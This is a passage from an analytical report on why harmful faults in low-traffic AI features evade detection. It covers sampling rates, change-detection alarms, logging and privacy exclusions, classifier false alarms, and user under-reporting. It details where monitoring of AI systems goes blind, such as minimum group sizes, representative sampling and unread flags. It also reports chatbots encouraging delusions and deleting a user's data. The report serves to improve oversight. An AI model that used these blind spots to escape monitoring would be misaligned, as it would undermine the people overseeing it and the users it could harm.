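Reviewers catch any given harmful interaction with probability sr, which is 0.5 percent in this example, so on average it takes 1/(sr), or 200, harmful interactions for them to catch one. This average doesn't depend on traffic or the failure rate. The small feature's fault lasts 10,000 times as long but causes harm at one ten-thousandth of the rate, so the expected number of harmful interactions before detection is the same.

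With equal sampling and equal recall, low traffic lengthens the delay without raising the expected harm before detection. In the earlier example of two features, a fault found after 300 days had done a tenth as much harm as one found after 3 days. That would be the usual result only if the company caught ten times as large a share of the harmful interactions in the smaller feature as in the larger one.

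The figure of 200 harmful interactions is also an average. Reviewers recognize the fault by the 139th harmful interaction half the time, but about one time in twenty they need more than 600.

The count also excludes harmful interactions that occur after someone recognizes the problem, and their number depends heavily on traffic. If a fix takes two days, the large feature produces another 2,000 harmful interactions in that time, ten times as many as before anyone noticed. The small feature will probably produce none. In a very popular product, faster repair can therefore prevent more harm than faster detection.

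A company may also shut down a small feature before anyone finds its fault. If the feature in the example runs for only a year, the expected number of harmful interactions before detection or shutdown is about 33 instead of 200. In that case low traffic reduces the harm, although the company probably never learns of it.

### When the delay still matters

The equal-harm result applies to each fault separately. Ten thousand features with 1,000 interactions a day each have the same combined traffic as the one large feature. If each has a different fault, the expected harm before detection is 200 interactions per feature, or 2 million in total, compared with about 200 for a single fault in the large feature. The number of separate faults can therefore matter much more than how long any one of them lasts.

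Equal sampling rates are also hard to maintain with a fixed number of reviewers. Recognizing one failure of this kind takes an average of 1/(pr), or 20,000, reviews in either feature. A 1 percent sample means 100,000 reviews a day in the large feature and 10 in the small one. If the company can't review that many and assigns its reviewers only to its biggest products, s is zero everywhere else, and reviewers will never find the small feature's fault. The equal-harm result gives no reason to leave small features out.

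For some failures, 200 harmful interactions is far too many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. Suppose that 1 in 500 of the harmful interactions is severe, such as a large unauthorized payment. In both features, the chance that a severe one happens by the time reviewers recognize the fault is about 29 percent. The large feature reaches that point within hours, so the company has little time to prevent a severe failure. The small feature takes years to reach it, and a deliberate test in that time could have found the fault before anyone lost money.

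Slow detection also matters when a company uses a small feature as a trial for a larger one. A 90-day trial of the small feature would produce about nine harmful interactions, but reviewers would have only a 4.4 percent chance of recognizing even one. If the company then launched the same system at 10 million interactions a day, the fault would produce 1,000 harmful interactions on the first day. Microsoft's test of Sydney in India had the same weakness if its traffic was as low as it seems, although at least one user complained.

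Finally, the same number of harmful interactions can affect many people or only a few. In a product with millions of users, 200 harmful interactions will mostly affect 200 different people once each. In a small feature with 300 regular users, 200 harmful interactions average two for every three users. If the feature is the only version in a minority language, for example, the harm stays within one community for years.

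### What a clean record can rule out

Reviewers often conclude that a feature is safe when they find nothing wrong. Surgeons have made the same mistake, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered them a simple correction in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They call it the rule of three and credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has a complication, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for the complication rate is about 3/n.

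If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 3.

By this rule, 300 reviews without a failure exclude only failure rates above 1 percent. They are almost no evidence against a fault that affects 1 interaction in 10,000, because 97 percent of samples that size would contain no failure even if the fault were present. Excluding rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 reviews without a failure. The small feature, at ten reviews a day, would need more than eight years to collect that many, while the large feature would need about seven hours.

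These figures assume that reviewers recognize every harmful interaction they read. If they recognize only a fraction r, the limit after n clean reviews becomes 3/(nr). If they recognize half, 300 clean reviews exclude only rates above 2 percent, and excluding rates above 1 in 10,000 for the small feature would take over 16 years.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that caused a patient to lose a limb or die. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The researchers also noted that a higher limit for a smaller series does not mean its operations were more dangerous. Likewise, a little-used feature with a limit of 1 percent may be as safe as a popular one with a limit of 1 in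 100,000.

Treating the limit as an estimate causes trouble when someone adds up the risks of many features. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. For example, if reviewers find nothing in 300 interactions from each of 100 features, the limit on each feature's failure rate is 1 percent. But together they have reviewed 30,000 interactions without finding a fault, so the limit on the average rate across the 100 features is 0.01 percent. One feature could still have a serious fault, though it is very unlikely that most of them do.

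Other information can narrow the range. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the clean record with what people already know about the risk, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". If a small feature runs on a heavily used model, that model's record also helps in estimating the feature's risk, though mainly the risk from faults in the model itself.

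### Alarms that watch for a rise

So far, we have assumed that one recognized failure is enough to reveal the fault. But automated monitoring often flags harmless interactions too, so a single alert is weak evidence, and the sign of a new fault is a rise in the frequency of alerts. The branch of statistics called quickest detection studies how to recognize a real change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms.

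The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at zero. After each observation x, it adds log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₁(x) is the probability of that observation if the change has happened and f₀(x) is its probability if it has not. Evidence of a change raises the score and evidence of normal operation lowers it, but the score never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Small signs of trouble can therefore add up over several days, whereas a method that judged each day separately would discard them.

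Lowering the alarm threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues simulate measurements whose average rises after the 500th by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise after 60 more measurements. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner but also raises a false alarm at measurement 112. They note that collecting 60 measurements takes a second if the system makes 60 per second, and two months if it makes one a day.

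When false alarms must be limited, no procedure is the fastest at detecting a change for every time the change could occur. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 to minimize the expected delay in the worst case. By that standard, CUSUM is close to the best possible method, and a slight modification of it is exactly optimal. Little-used features have long delays mainly because they produce little data, so a better detection method could not shorten those delays much.

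Xie and colleagues approximate the detection delay as |log α|/D when the false-alarm rate is very low. Here α is the false-alarm rate per observation, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which each observation after the change raises the monitor's score. Suppose a feature normally produces three alerts a week, all of them false, and a fault doubles this to six. If the monitor checks the count daily and its operator accepts one false alarm a year, log 365 is 5.9 and D is about 0.17, so the delay is about 36 days. The monitor would detect the same doubling on the first day in a feature with 3,000 alerts a week. The approximation is rough for counts as small as three a week, and an operator who sets the threshold by simulation can do somewhat better.

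Each feature needs its own alarm, so false alarms add up. If each of 1,000 features has one false alarm a year, the company gets almost three a day. Reducing that to one a year for the whole company would lengthen the detection delay in the example to about 77 days.

Faults that double the number of alerts are easy to detect. Suppose that software screens every interaction in the small feature from the first example and flags half of the harmful ones. The fault then adds only about one alert every three weeks to the usual three a week. The extra alerts would take almost two years to reach two standard deviations of the normal total. An employee who read every alert and recognized the harmful ones would detect the fault in 20 days on average. In a small feature, reading three or four alerts a week takes little time and is far more informative than counting them.

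Hospitals are a good test of the problem because they report the same kinds of failure but differ greatly in size. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated CUSUM charts for hospitals in Germany with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. One measure was the share of very premature infants who needed surgery for a dangerous bowel infection, normally 1.25 percent. With 7 patients a year, 92 percent of simulated years had no such surgery. When the odds of surgery doubled, 84 percent still had none, so in most years no statistical method could have distinguished the doubled odds from the normal ones.

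Most of the charts for small hospitals raised no alarm within the year, even when care had worsened. Lowering the threshold didn't solve this. On the bowel infection measure, the lowest workable setting raised an alarm after a single case, and about 15 percent of hospitals with normal care got a false alarm. For large hospitals, the most sensitive chart for delayed hip surgery, which normally affected 19 percent of patients, detected a tripling of the odds more than 99 percent of the time. Hubig and colleagues suggest combining several years of data for small hospitals and investigating rare adverse events individually.

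Statisticians have adapted these methods to rare events with some success. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) recommends a CUSUM that updates after every case for monitoring problems such as birth defects. But whoever designs the chart must choose in advance how large a rise to look for, and nobody knows the failure rate of an undiscovered fault. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* covers the case where both the time of the change and the new rate are unknown. CUSUM is optimal when each extra day of delay does the same harm, but *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) shows that it can do arbitrarily badly when the daily harm rises fast enough. This could happen with a fault that spreads, such as when one agent passes faulty instructions to others.

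### When failures are not independent

The Poisson assumption is most reasonable for popular features, so the calculation is least reliable for little-used ones, where delays are longest. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a combined stream of events tends to be approximately Poisson when many independent sources each contribute a small part of it. With 10 million interactions a day, no single user contributes much. But a feature with a dozen regular users may get half its traffic from one of them, and if that person never does whatever triggers the fault, the wait could be far longer than the formula suggests.

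Failures can also come in clusters. Suppose harmful interactions occur 20 at a time, all in one long conversation, and reviewers read whole conversations. They will almost certainly recognize the problem in any affected conversation they open, but they open only 1 in 100. On average, 100 affected conversations occur before reviewers open one. Those conversations contain 2,000 harmful interactions, compared with 200 when failures occur separately. In the small feature, the average wait becomes 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

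Reviewers could instead sample individual messages, which would spread their attention over more conversations. The expected harm would return to about 200 if they still recognized half of the harmful messages. They may well recognize fewer, because in conversations like those in which ChatGPT encouraged delusions, many of the messages would have looked harmless on their own.

The choice of what to review also has to be random. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on splitting a Poisson process, an independent coin flip decides where each event goes. Reviewers who read only the opening of each conversation are not sampling this way. However many openings they read, they would rarely see a fault like the new Bing's, which Microsoft linked to very long sessions.

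When the failure rate changes over time, NIST's handbook suggests approximating it by a series of constant rates, each lasting a week or a month, and adding up the expected events. If the small feature's traffic grows by 10 percent a month, the expected number of recognized failures reaches one after about 21 months, compared with five and a half years with constant traffic. If traffic halves every year, the expected total never exceeds 0.26, which leaves a 77 percent chance that reviewers never recognize the fault. Meta's profiles, which users mostly ignored, may have been closer to the second case.

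The expected number of harmful interactions before detection is still 200 in the growing feature, because the chance of catching each one has not changed. That chance would fall if the company sampled a smaller share of interactions as traffic grew, which is tempting when the number of reviewers stays the same.

Failure rates can also vary widely between inputs, which a single average doesn't show. Jones and colleagues give each query its own elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular behavior. They find that a few queries often account for much of the risk. A fault that makes every query fail once in 10,000 attempts has the same average failure rate as a fault that occurs every time a query contains a phrase found in 1 query in 10,000. With the second fault, someone who uses that phrase every day gets a harmful answer every day, while people who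 never use it don't encounter the fault.

Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast failures that a small test has not produced. They estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, measure how the highest values grow with the number of queries, and extend the trend to larger numbers. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

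For a feature with 1,000 interactions a day, 900 queries is less than one day's traffic and 90,000 is three months' worth. An operator could in principle use the first day's queries to estimate the worst risk of the coming quarter, instead of waiting 2,000 days. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and it bases each forecast on only the ten highest probabilities. If the fault appears only in a language or with a tool that nobody used on the first day, the forecast can miss it.

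## Where automated monitoring loses sight of small features

The waiting times calculated so far treat review as a single step, in which reviewers pick an interaction, read it, and either recognize the harm or miss it. Real monitoring has more steps. The company needs a record of the interaction and permission to look at it. Its software then has to select and flag the interaction, and often group it with similar cases, before a person reads it and tells someone who can change the feature. OpenAI, for example, says it enforces its rules with classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists that look for violations, and that staff may then review what these tools flag.

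A small feature produces so few harmful interactions that losses at a single monitoring step can leave none to detect, while a large feature can lose most of its harmful interactions across all the steps and still have many left.

### Records and permission

A model that runs entirely on a user's phone sends its maker no data unless the maker built it to do so. When a feature combines several systems, such as a model, a search tool and a payment service, each may keep only its own part of the record. Practitioners at the workshops behind the NIST review by Rao and colleagues named logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. Logging is harder still with several agents, because communication delays make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant.

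Unusual setups are the most likely to fall outside a standard logging system. In March 2026, OpenAI stated that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding-agent traffic, mostly in custom or local setups (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

A company may have no right to examine its logs, even if they are complete. Anthropic studies conversations in bulk with a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Claude summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, so that analysts can see patterns without reading what users wrote. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it leaves out all business customers. For safety work, it adds some of the traffic that reaches Claude through its API, but still excludes certain accounts, such as trusted organizations with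 zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their data. OpenAI has a method for finding misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations that covers only users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models.

These exclusions are reasonable, and in a product with millions of users they barely affect detection. If half the users opt out, the other half still run into the same faults. But the users of a small feature are often covered by the same contract. If a company builds an assistant for one hospital, and the hospital has a zero-retention agreement, none of the interactions can be reviewed, so this kind of monitoring won't detect a fault however much the assistant is used.

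Losses at successive monitoring steps also compound. Suppose that half of a feature's interactions are open to review, the company samples a tenth of those, and its classifier flags 90 percent of the harmful ones it checks. The company would then catch 4.5 percent of all harmful interactions. If a fault makes 1 interaction in 10,000 harmful, the company would catch 45 a day in a feature with 10 million daily interactions, but only about one every 222 days in a feature with 1,000.

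### What a representative sample contains

Companies usually sample in proportion to traffic because they want to know how a model behaves overall. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took de-identified conversations that were "broadly representative" of recent traffic to an earlier model, had the new model write the last answer again, and labeled the results automatically. This is a sensible way to estimate the average rate of bad behavior, but it reveals almost nothing about a feature that handles 1,000 of every 10 million interactions. A representative sample of 100,000 would include about ten from that feature. If 1 in 10,000 of the feature's interactions is harmful, the chance that the sample includes a harmful one is about 0.1 percent.

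Monitoring teams can, however, sample a particular feature's conversations directly, whatever its share of traffic. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024. The company had Claude pick out conversations that used this ability and ran Clio on a large sample of them, rather than waiting for them to turn up in a general sample. Staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts. The same approach would work for a small feature, but someone has to decide that the feature deserves it, and a major launch gets that attention much more easily than a regional test.

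Computing cost is seldom a good reason to leave a small feature out of monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81. At that rate, processing every conversation in a feature with 1,000 conversations a day would cost about $180 a year. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation. An agent's log can be many times longer, but the cost would still be modest for any company that runs its own AI products.

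### How software picks out suspicious conversations

OpenAI's method starts with users' reactions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI judges, models that assess other models' output, to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening. The judges then checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it, and software grouped the findings into themes. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

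The method can catch errors that are hard to see in the answer alone. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it, lost all of their data and complained. A judge who saw only the code might well have approved it.

A filter that doubles the odds of finding a violation is still weak. Suppose, for illustration, that sentiment worsens in 5 percent of conversations. Those conversations would contain about a tenth of all violations. Across ChatGPT as a whole, that is a great many, enough to show every common kind of failure. In the small feature from the earlier example, which produces one harmful interaction every ten days, the filter would catch about one every three and a half months.

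This kind of monitoring also works only if people react. Users whom ChatGPT drew into delusions were often enthusiastic, so their conversations might never have stood out. When a person gives an agent a single instruction and reads only the finished result, as in the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post, there is no later message that could show a change in mood.

Sheahan checked the method by having the judges compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone. They found differences that users had already complained about publicly, such as GPT-5's colder tone. This is good evidence that the method works for models with very heavy traffic, but the comparison didn't test it on a feature with only a few thousand conversations. More capable judges were better at finding real problems while avoiding false alarms, but they can't make up for a shortage of conversations.

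A more common design uses a filter that needs little compute to choose which responses go to a judge that needs much more. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, looked for eight behaviors that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or urging a user to replace human relationships with the chatbot. First, a simple statistical model scores each response for each behavior. The researchers set its thresholds low enough to catch at least 90 percent of the true cases in a set of human-labeled examples. Only responses that meet a threshold go to an AI judge, and the system reports a behavior only if both stages detect it.

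On a separate set of human-labeled responses, the filter and the judge together found 76 percent of true cases, and 86 percent of their reports were correct. The judge alone found 78 percent, and 80 percent of its reports were correct. Adding the filter therefore lowered recall by only two percentage points, and it cut the number of calls to the judge by 73 percent. On 10,066 responses from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, it cut them by 97.1 percent. The reduction was larger because the behaviors were much rarer there than in the test set, which the researchers had deliberately filled with them.

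Savings like these make it practical to screen everything, which should help small features more than any other change so far. But nobody knows how many true cases the filter missed on WildChat, because the researchers did not label the responses it rejected. The reported WildChat results are also hard to reconcile. The two-stage system flagged 1.5 percent of responses and the judge alone flagged 0.4 percent, although the system should flag nothing the judge would reject.

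Akpinar and colleagues used a sample of only English conversations, and their training data left out role-play. On conversations from the companion app Replika, the judge flagged 26.7 percent of responses for claiming a physical body, often where the chatbot narrated actions between asterisks. The trained filters flagged far fewer. The researchers could not tell whether the filters were missing real cases or the judge was wrongly flagging fiction. Either way, a filter that works well on ordinary chat may perform quite differently on a persona that only role-plays, and a persona with few users gives its operator few examples to check.

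Anthropic found similar gaps in its own classifiers when it used Clio to check them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the classifiers flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31 percent in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed explicit material when the user had asked for a translation. They also raised false alarms over job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. Recall and the false-alarm rate therefore depend on what a feature's users talk about. Under settings that suit the rest of a product, almost all the alerts from an assistant for tabletop games could be false. Anthropic noticed these problems by comparing groups of conversations, so it could find them only where there were enough conversations to form a group.

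Language appears to be a smaller obstacle, at least for sorting conversations by topic. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations in 15 languages, with more than 1,200 in each. Accuracy ranged from about 93 percent in Georgian to 95 percent in English. However, each language made up a roughly equal share of the test, unlike in real traffic, and the test measured whether Clio recognized the topic of a conversation, not whether it recognized harm.

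### What a flag is worth

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. This would happen, for example, if 1 interaction in 10,000 were harmful and a classifier checked every interaction, flagging 90 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Large feature | Small feature |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions per day | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful interactions per day | 1,000 | 0.1 |
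| True flags per day | 900 | 0.09, or one every 11 days |
| False flags per day | 99,990 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are true | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A flag is equally likely to be true in both features, but the large feature gets 900 true flags a day. If they all come from the same fault, they resemble one another, so software that sorts flags by similarity can group them. An analyst will notice 900 reports of the same strange behavior even among 100,000 unrelated ones. The small feature gets about three true flags and 300 false ones in a month. Three similar flags are too few to stand out as a group, and an employee who reads the flags one by one will go through more than a hundred false alarms for every true one and be strongly tempted to stop.

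A second check helps a great deal. If an AI judge read every flag, again keeping 90 percent of the true ones and 1 percent of the false, the small feature would have one flag left every five or six days, and almost half of those would be true. Anyone who read them would see the first true one after about 12 days on average. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because text that misleads one model often misleads another. Still, existing tools could readily catch the small feature's fault if somebody read individual flags rather than waiting for a group to form.

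### Why small groups disappear

Some monitoring systems deliberately remove small groups of conversations. The research version of Clio keeps a group only if it contains a minimum number of conversations and different accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that these minimums keep results from revealing information about individuals or small groups of customers. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15, so the rule is meant to hide a feature with that few users.

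Anthropic's descriptions of Clio don't include the minimum group sizes. Anthropic also keeps secret how many groups Clio sorts conversations into, because abusers could use the number to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives "< 50" chats as an example of a group that Clio would drop. Documentation for Anthropic's Economic Index, hosted on the data-sharing site Baselight, requires at least 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state, but those limits apply to geographic statistics, not to Clio's groups.

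If the minimum were 50, the large feature in the example would collect that many true flags in 80 minutes. The small feature would need about 18 months, even if the software grouped every flag into the same pattern and kept the early ones that long.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations using the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try to identify users from the results. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out a plan to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies, so that only tools with a very large number of users could be identified this way. The change will improve privacy but make small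 features even harder for outside researchers to see.

Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio without the minimum group sizes that protect privacy, and a small number of authorized employees can trace its results back to individual accounts. The minimums therefore don't cause Anthropic itself to miss a fault in a small feature. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors, including a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

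A rare fault can also go unnoticed in a large group of conversations. To name a group, Claude reads a random sample of 50 summaries from it and is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of them rather than one or two. If 1 conversation in 100 has the fault, the sample will miss it about 60 percent of the time. Even if the sample includes an affected conversation, a name that follows the instructions will probably not mention the fault.

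### Averages and alerts

Many companies also monitor overall rates, such as the share of answers that users reject or that a test marks as wrong. A rate for the whole product can hide serious problems in part of it. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes infrastructure bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The bugs did not involve harmful behavior, but they show how uneven a problem can be when the average looks normal.

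The first bug began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The share grew after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic on 29 August, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour two days later. About 30 percent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. Users who had one request misrouted were likely to have it happen again, so some got a run of bad answers while most got none.

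Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught the decline users were reporting. The three overlapping bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints confusing, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. If, hypothetically, the misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often than usual, the first bug would initially have raised the overall failure rate by only 0.08 points. A problem in a small feature can affect the overall rate even less. If a feature with 1,000 of a product's 10 million daily interactions gave a harmful answer every time, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise by 0.01 points.

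Giving each feature its own alert works badly when traffic is low, as engineers who run ordinary web services have long known. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) gives the example of a service that receives ten requests an hour and has a target of answering 99.9 percent of them successfully. A single failure makes that hour's error rate 10 percent and uses up about 14 percent of the month's allowed failures, since the target permits only about seven in 30 days. An alert sensitive enough to catch a real problem will therefore also go off over a single stray error.

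Google's engineers suggest several ways to handle low traffic. A team can add artificial traffic, monitor related small services together, or change the software so that a single failure matters less, for example by retrying the request automatically. It can also accept a lower reliability target or measure over a longer period. Retrying works for a web page that fails to load, but it can't undo a payment that an AI agent has already sent. A more basic problem is that the server records a chatbot's harmful answer as a success, whereas it usually records a failed request as an error.

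Monitoring small features together makes a fault in their shared model easier to find, but it makes a mistake in one feature's instructions or tools almost impossible to find. Suppose that 100 features each handle 1,000 interactions a day, with the classifier from the earlier example, and that an analyst watches for a rise in the number of flags. If one feature is monitored alone, the extra flags from a fault would take more than 13 years to reach two standard deviations of the normal total. Watching the combined total reduces this to about seven weeks if the fault is in the model that all 100 features share. If only one feature has the fault, watching the combined total raises the figure to about 1,350 years, because the same extra flags are mixed with a hundred times as many false ones.

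### Whose flags get read

A person usually has to review the behavior at some point, and the number of reviewers is limited. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from the journalism nonprofit Pulitzer Center, describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

When reviewers are this scarce, how they divide their time can undo the benefit of screening every interaction. Suppose the large and small features in the table send their flags to one queue, and reviewers can read 500 a day, chosen at random. They would read about half a percent of all flags, including four or five true flags a day from the large feature but only one every six years from the small feature, even though software had checked every interaction in it. Starting with the largest groups of similar flags would be worse for the small feature, because reviewers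 might never get to its flags.

Flags from automated monitoring are of little use until someone reads them. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a user who had come to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him, although this doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag at the time. ChatGPT is one of the most heavily used products in the world, but better detection tools would still have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

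Some monitoring work takes as much effort for a small feature as for a large one. Someone has to decide what counts as a failure, collect examples, set thresholds and learn what normal use looks like. Akpinar and colleagues needed human labels on 644 responses to tune and test their detectors, and they warn against assuming that a detector's probability estimates will hold for new traffic. A company with 1,000 features may be able to afford the computing to monitor all of them but lack the staff to do this work for each one. Practitioners at the NIST workshops said that differences between features also make it hard to build one monitoring tool for a whole platform.

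The incentives also favor large features. Workshop participants told NIST that customers had to want monitoring before they would pay for it, that companies had little reason to report incidents, and that developers in high-stakes fields still tended to move fast and break things. Several mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. The NIST review draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The workshop comments are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they are anonymous and include no figures, so they can't show how often a company neglects a small feature for these reasons.

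### Features without an owner

After a reviewer recognizes a fault, the report has to reach someone who can fix it, but monitoring teams often expect problems caused by users. Tamkin and colleagues describe three patterns of abuse that Clio uncovered: accounts producing spam for search engines, accounts generating sexual role-play, and accounts reselling access to Claude. The trust and safety team could solve all three by removing the users responsible. If the fault is in the feature's own instructions, banning users doesn't fix it. The team has to find whoever maintains those instructions and persuade them to make a change.

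This should be easy for a flagship product but can be hard for an old experiment. Rao and colleagues list responsibility for monitoring among the field's open questions. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. When one company built the model and another runs the feature, each may assume that the other is monitoring it, and privacy promises to business customers can prevent them from sharing the logs that would settle the matter.

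There is little direct evidence about AI features that no longer have a team responsible for them. A company that has forgotten about a feature is unlikely to publish figures on it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a neglected product still has a team. The two little-used features with the best public records are consistent with a lack of ownership but don't prove it. The support representative who answered a complaint about Sydney did not seem to know what the product was, although other employees were certainly working on it. Meta kept the chatbots behind its AI-run profiles running for months after the last posts. If someone at Meta was still responsible for them, that person either left the blocking bug in place or never learned of it.

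## Why small features produce few user reports

A user's complaint can reveal a fault even in a feature that has no monitoring and no team responsible for it. But most harmful interactions never lead to a complaint, so a feature with only a few dozen such interactions a year can go years without receiving any complaints.

### From harm to a useful report

A harmful interaction leads to a useful report only if five conditions hold:

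1. The user notices the harm.
2. The user blames the AI rather than chance or a mistake of their own.
3. The user finds a way to report it.
4. The user makes the effort.
5. The report reaches someone who connects it with others like it.

The probabilities of getting through each step multiply, so if half the cases that reached each of the five steps got through it, only 3 percent would end in a useful report. If any step is impossible, there will be no useful reports. This may have happened with Meta's AI-run profiles, which users could not report. The complaints about Sydney in India got through every step except the last.

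Some users never find a way to report harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) notes that not every AI developer has a channel for such reports, and that existing forms don't always ask what happened. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of the 78 who explained why they had never used ChatGPT's feedback features, 34.6 percent did not know about them.

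People who give feedback often have something other than harm in mind. Among the 152 respondents in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, well behind improving the system and reporting bugs. Only 11.2 percent had heard back. Daily users were more likely to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so a feature that people try once or twice probably gets fewer ratings per interaction than one they use every day. Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who had given feedback, so their survey can't be used to estimate how common feedback is.

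### How often people report

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined usage logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. About 7 percent of turns contained a message with negative sentiment, so developers expressed dissatisfaction more than ten times as often as they rated a turn. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rating rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

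According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users gave at least one rating in 19 percent of conversations with a Meta research chatbot, compared with 2 percent at Google. They gave a thumbs-down to 2.2 percent of the chatbot's responses. But when paid reviewers checked a sample of responses that nobody had rated, they judged 17.5 percent bad. Users therefore flagged at most about 12 percent of the bad responses. Most of their complaints were about nonsense or changes of subject, and they marked only 0.1 percent of responses as inappropriate.

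None of these figures measures the share of harmed users who report the harm. Medical researchers have come closer to measuring this, because they can search intensively for drug side effects and then check how many reached the ordinary reporting system. Hazell and Shakir collected such studies in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). According to the summary of their results in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94 percent across 37 studies from 12 countries, with the middle half of the estimates between 82 and 98 percent. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

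Even severe drug reactions evidently go unreported in some cases, and the share reported varies widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring program. At one Australian center, 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, which covers 2012 to 2021, says that current estimates of under-reporting by sex, age group or type of reporter are not available for Germany.

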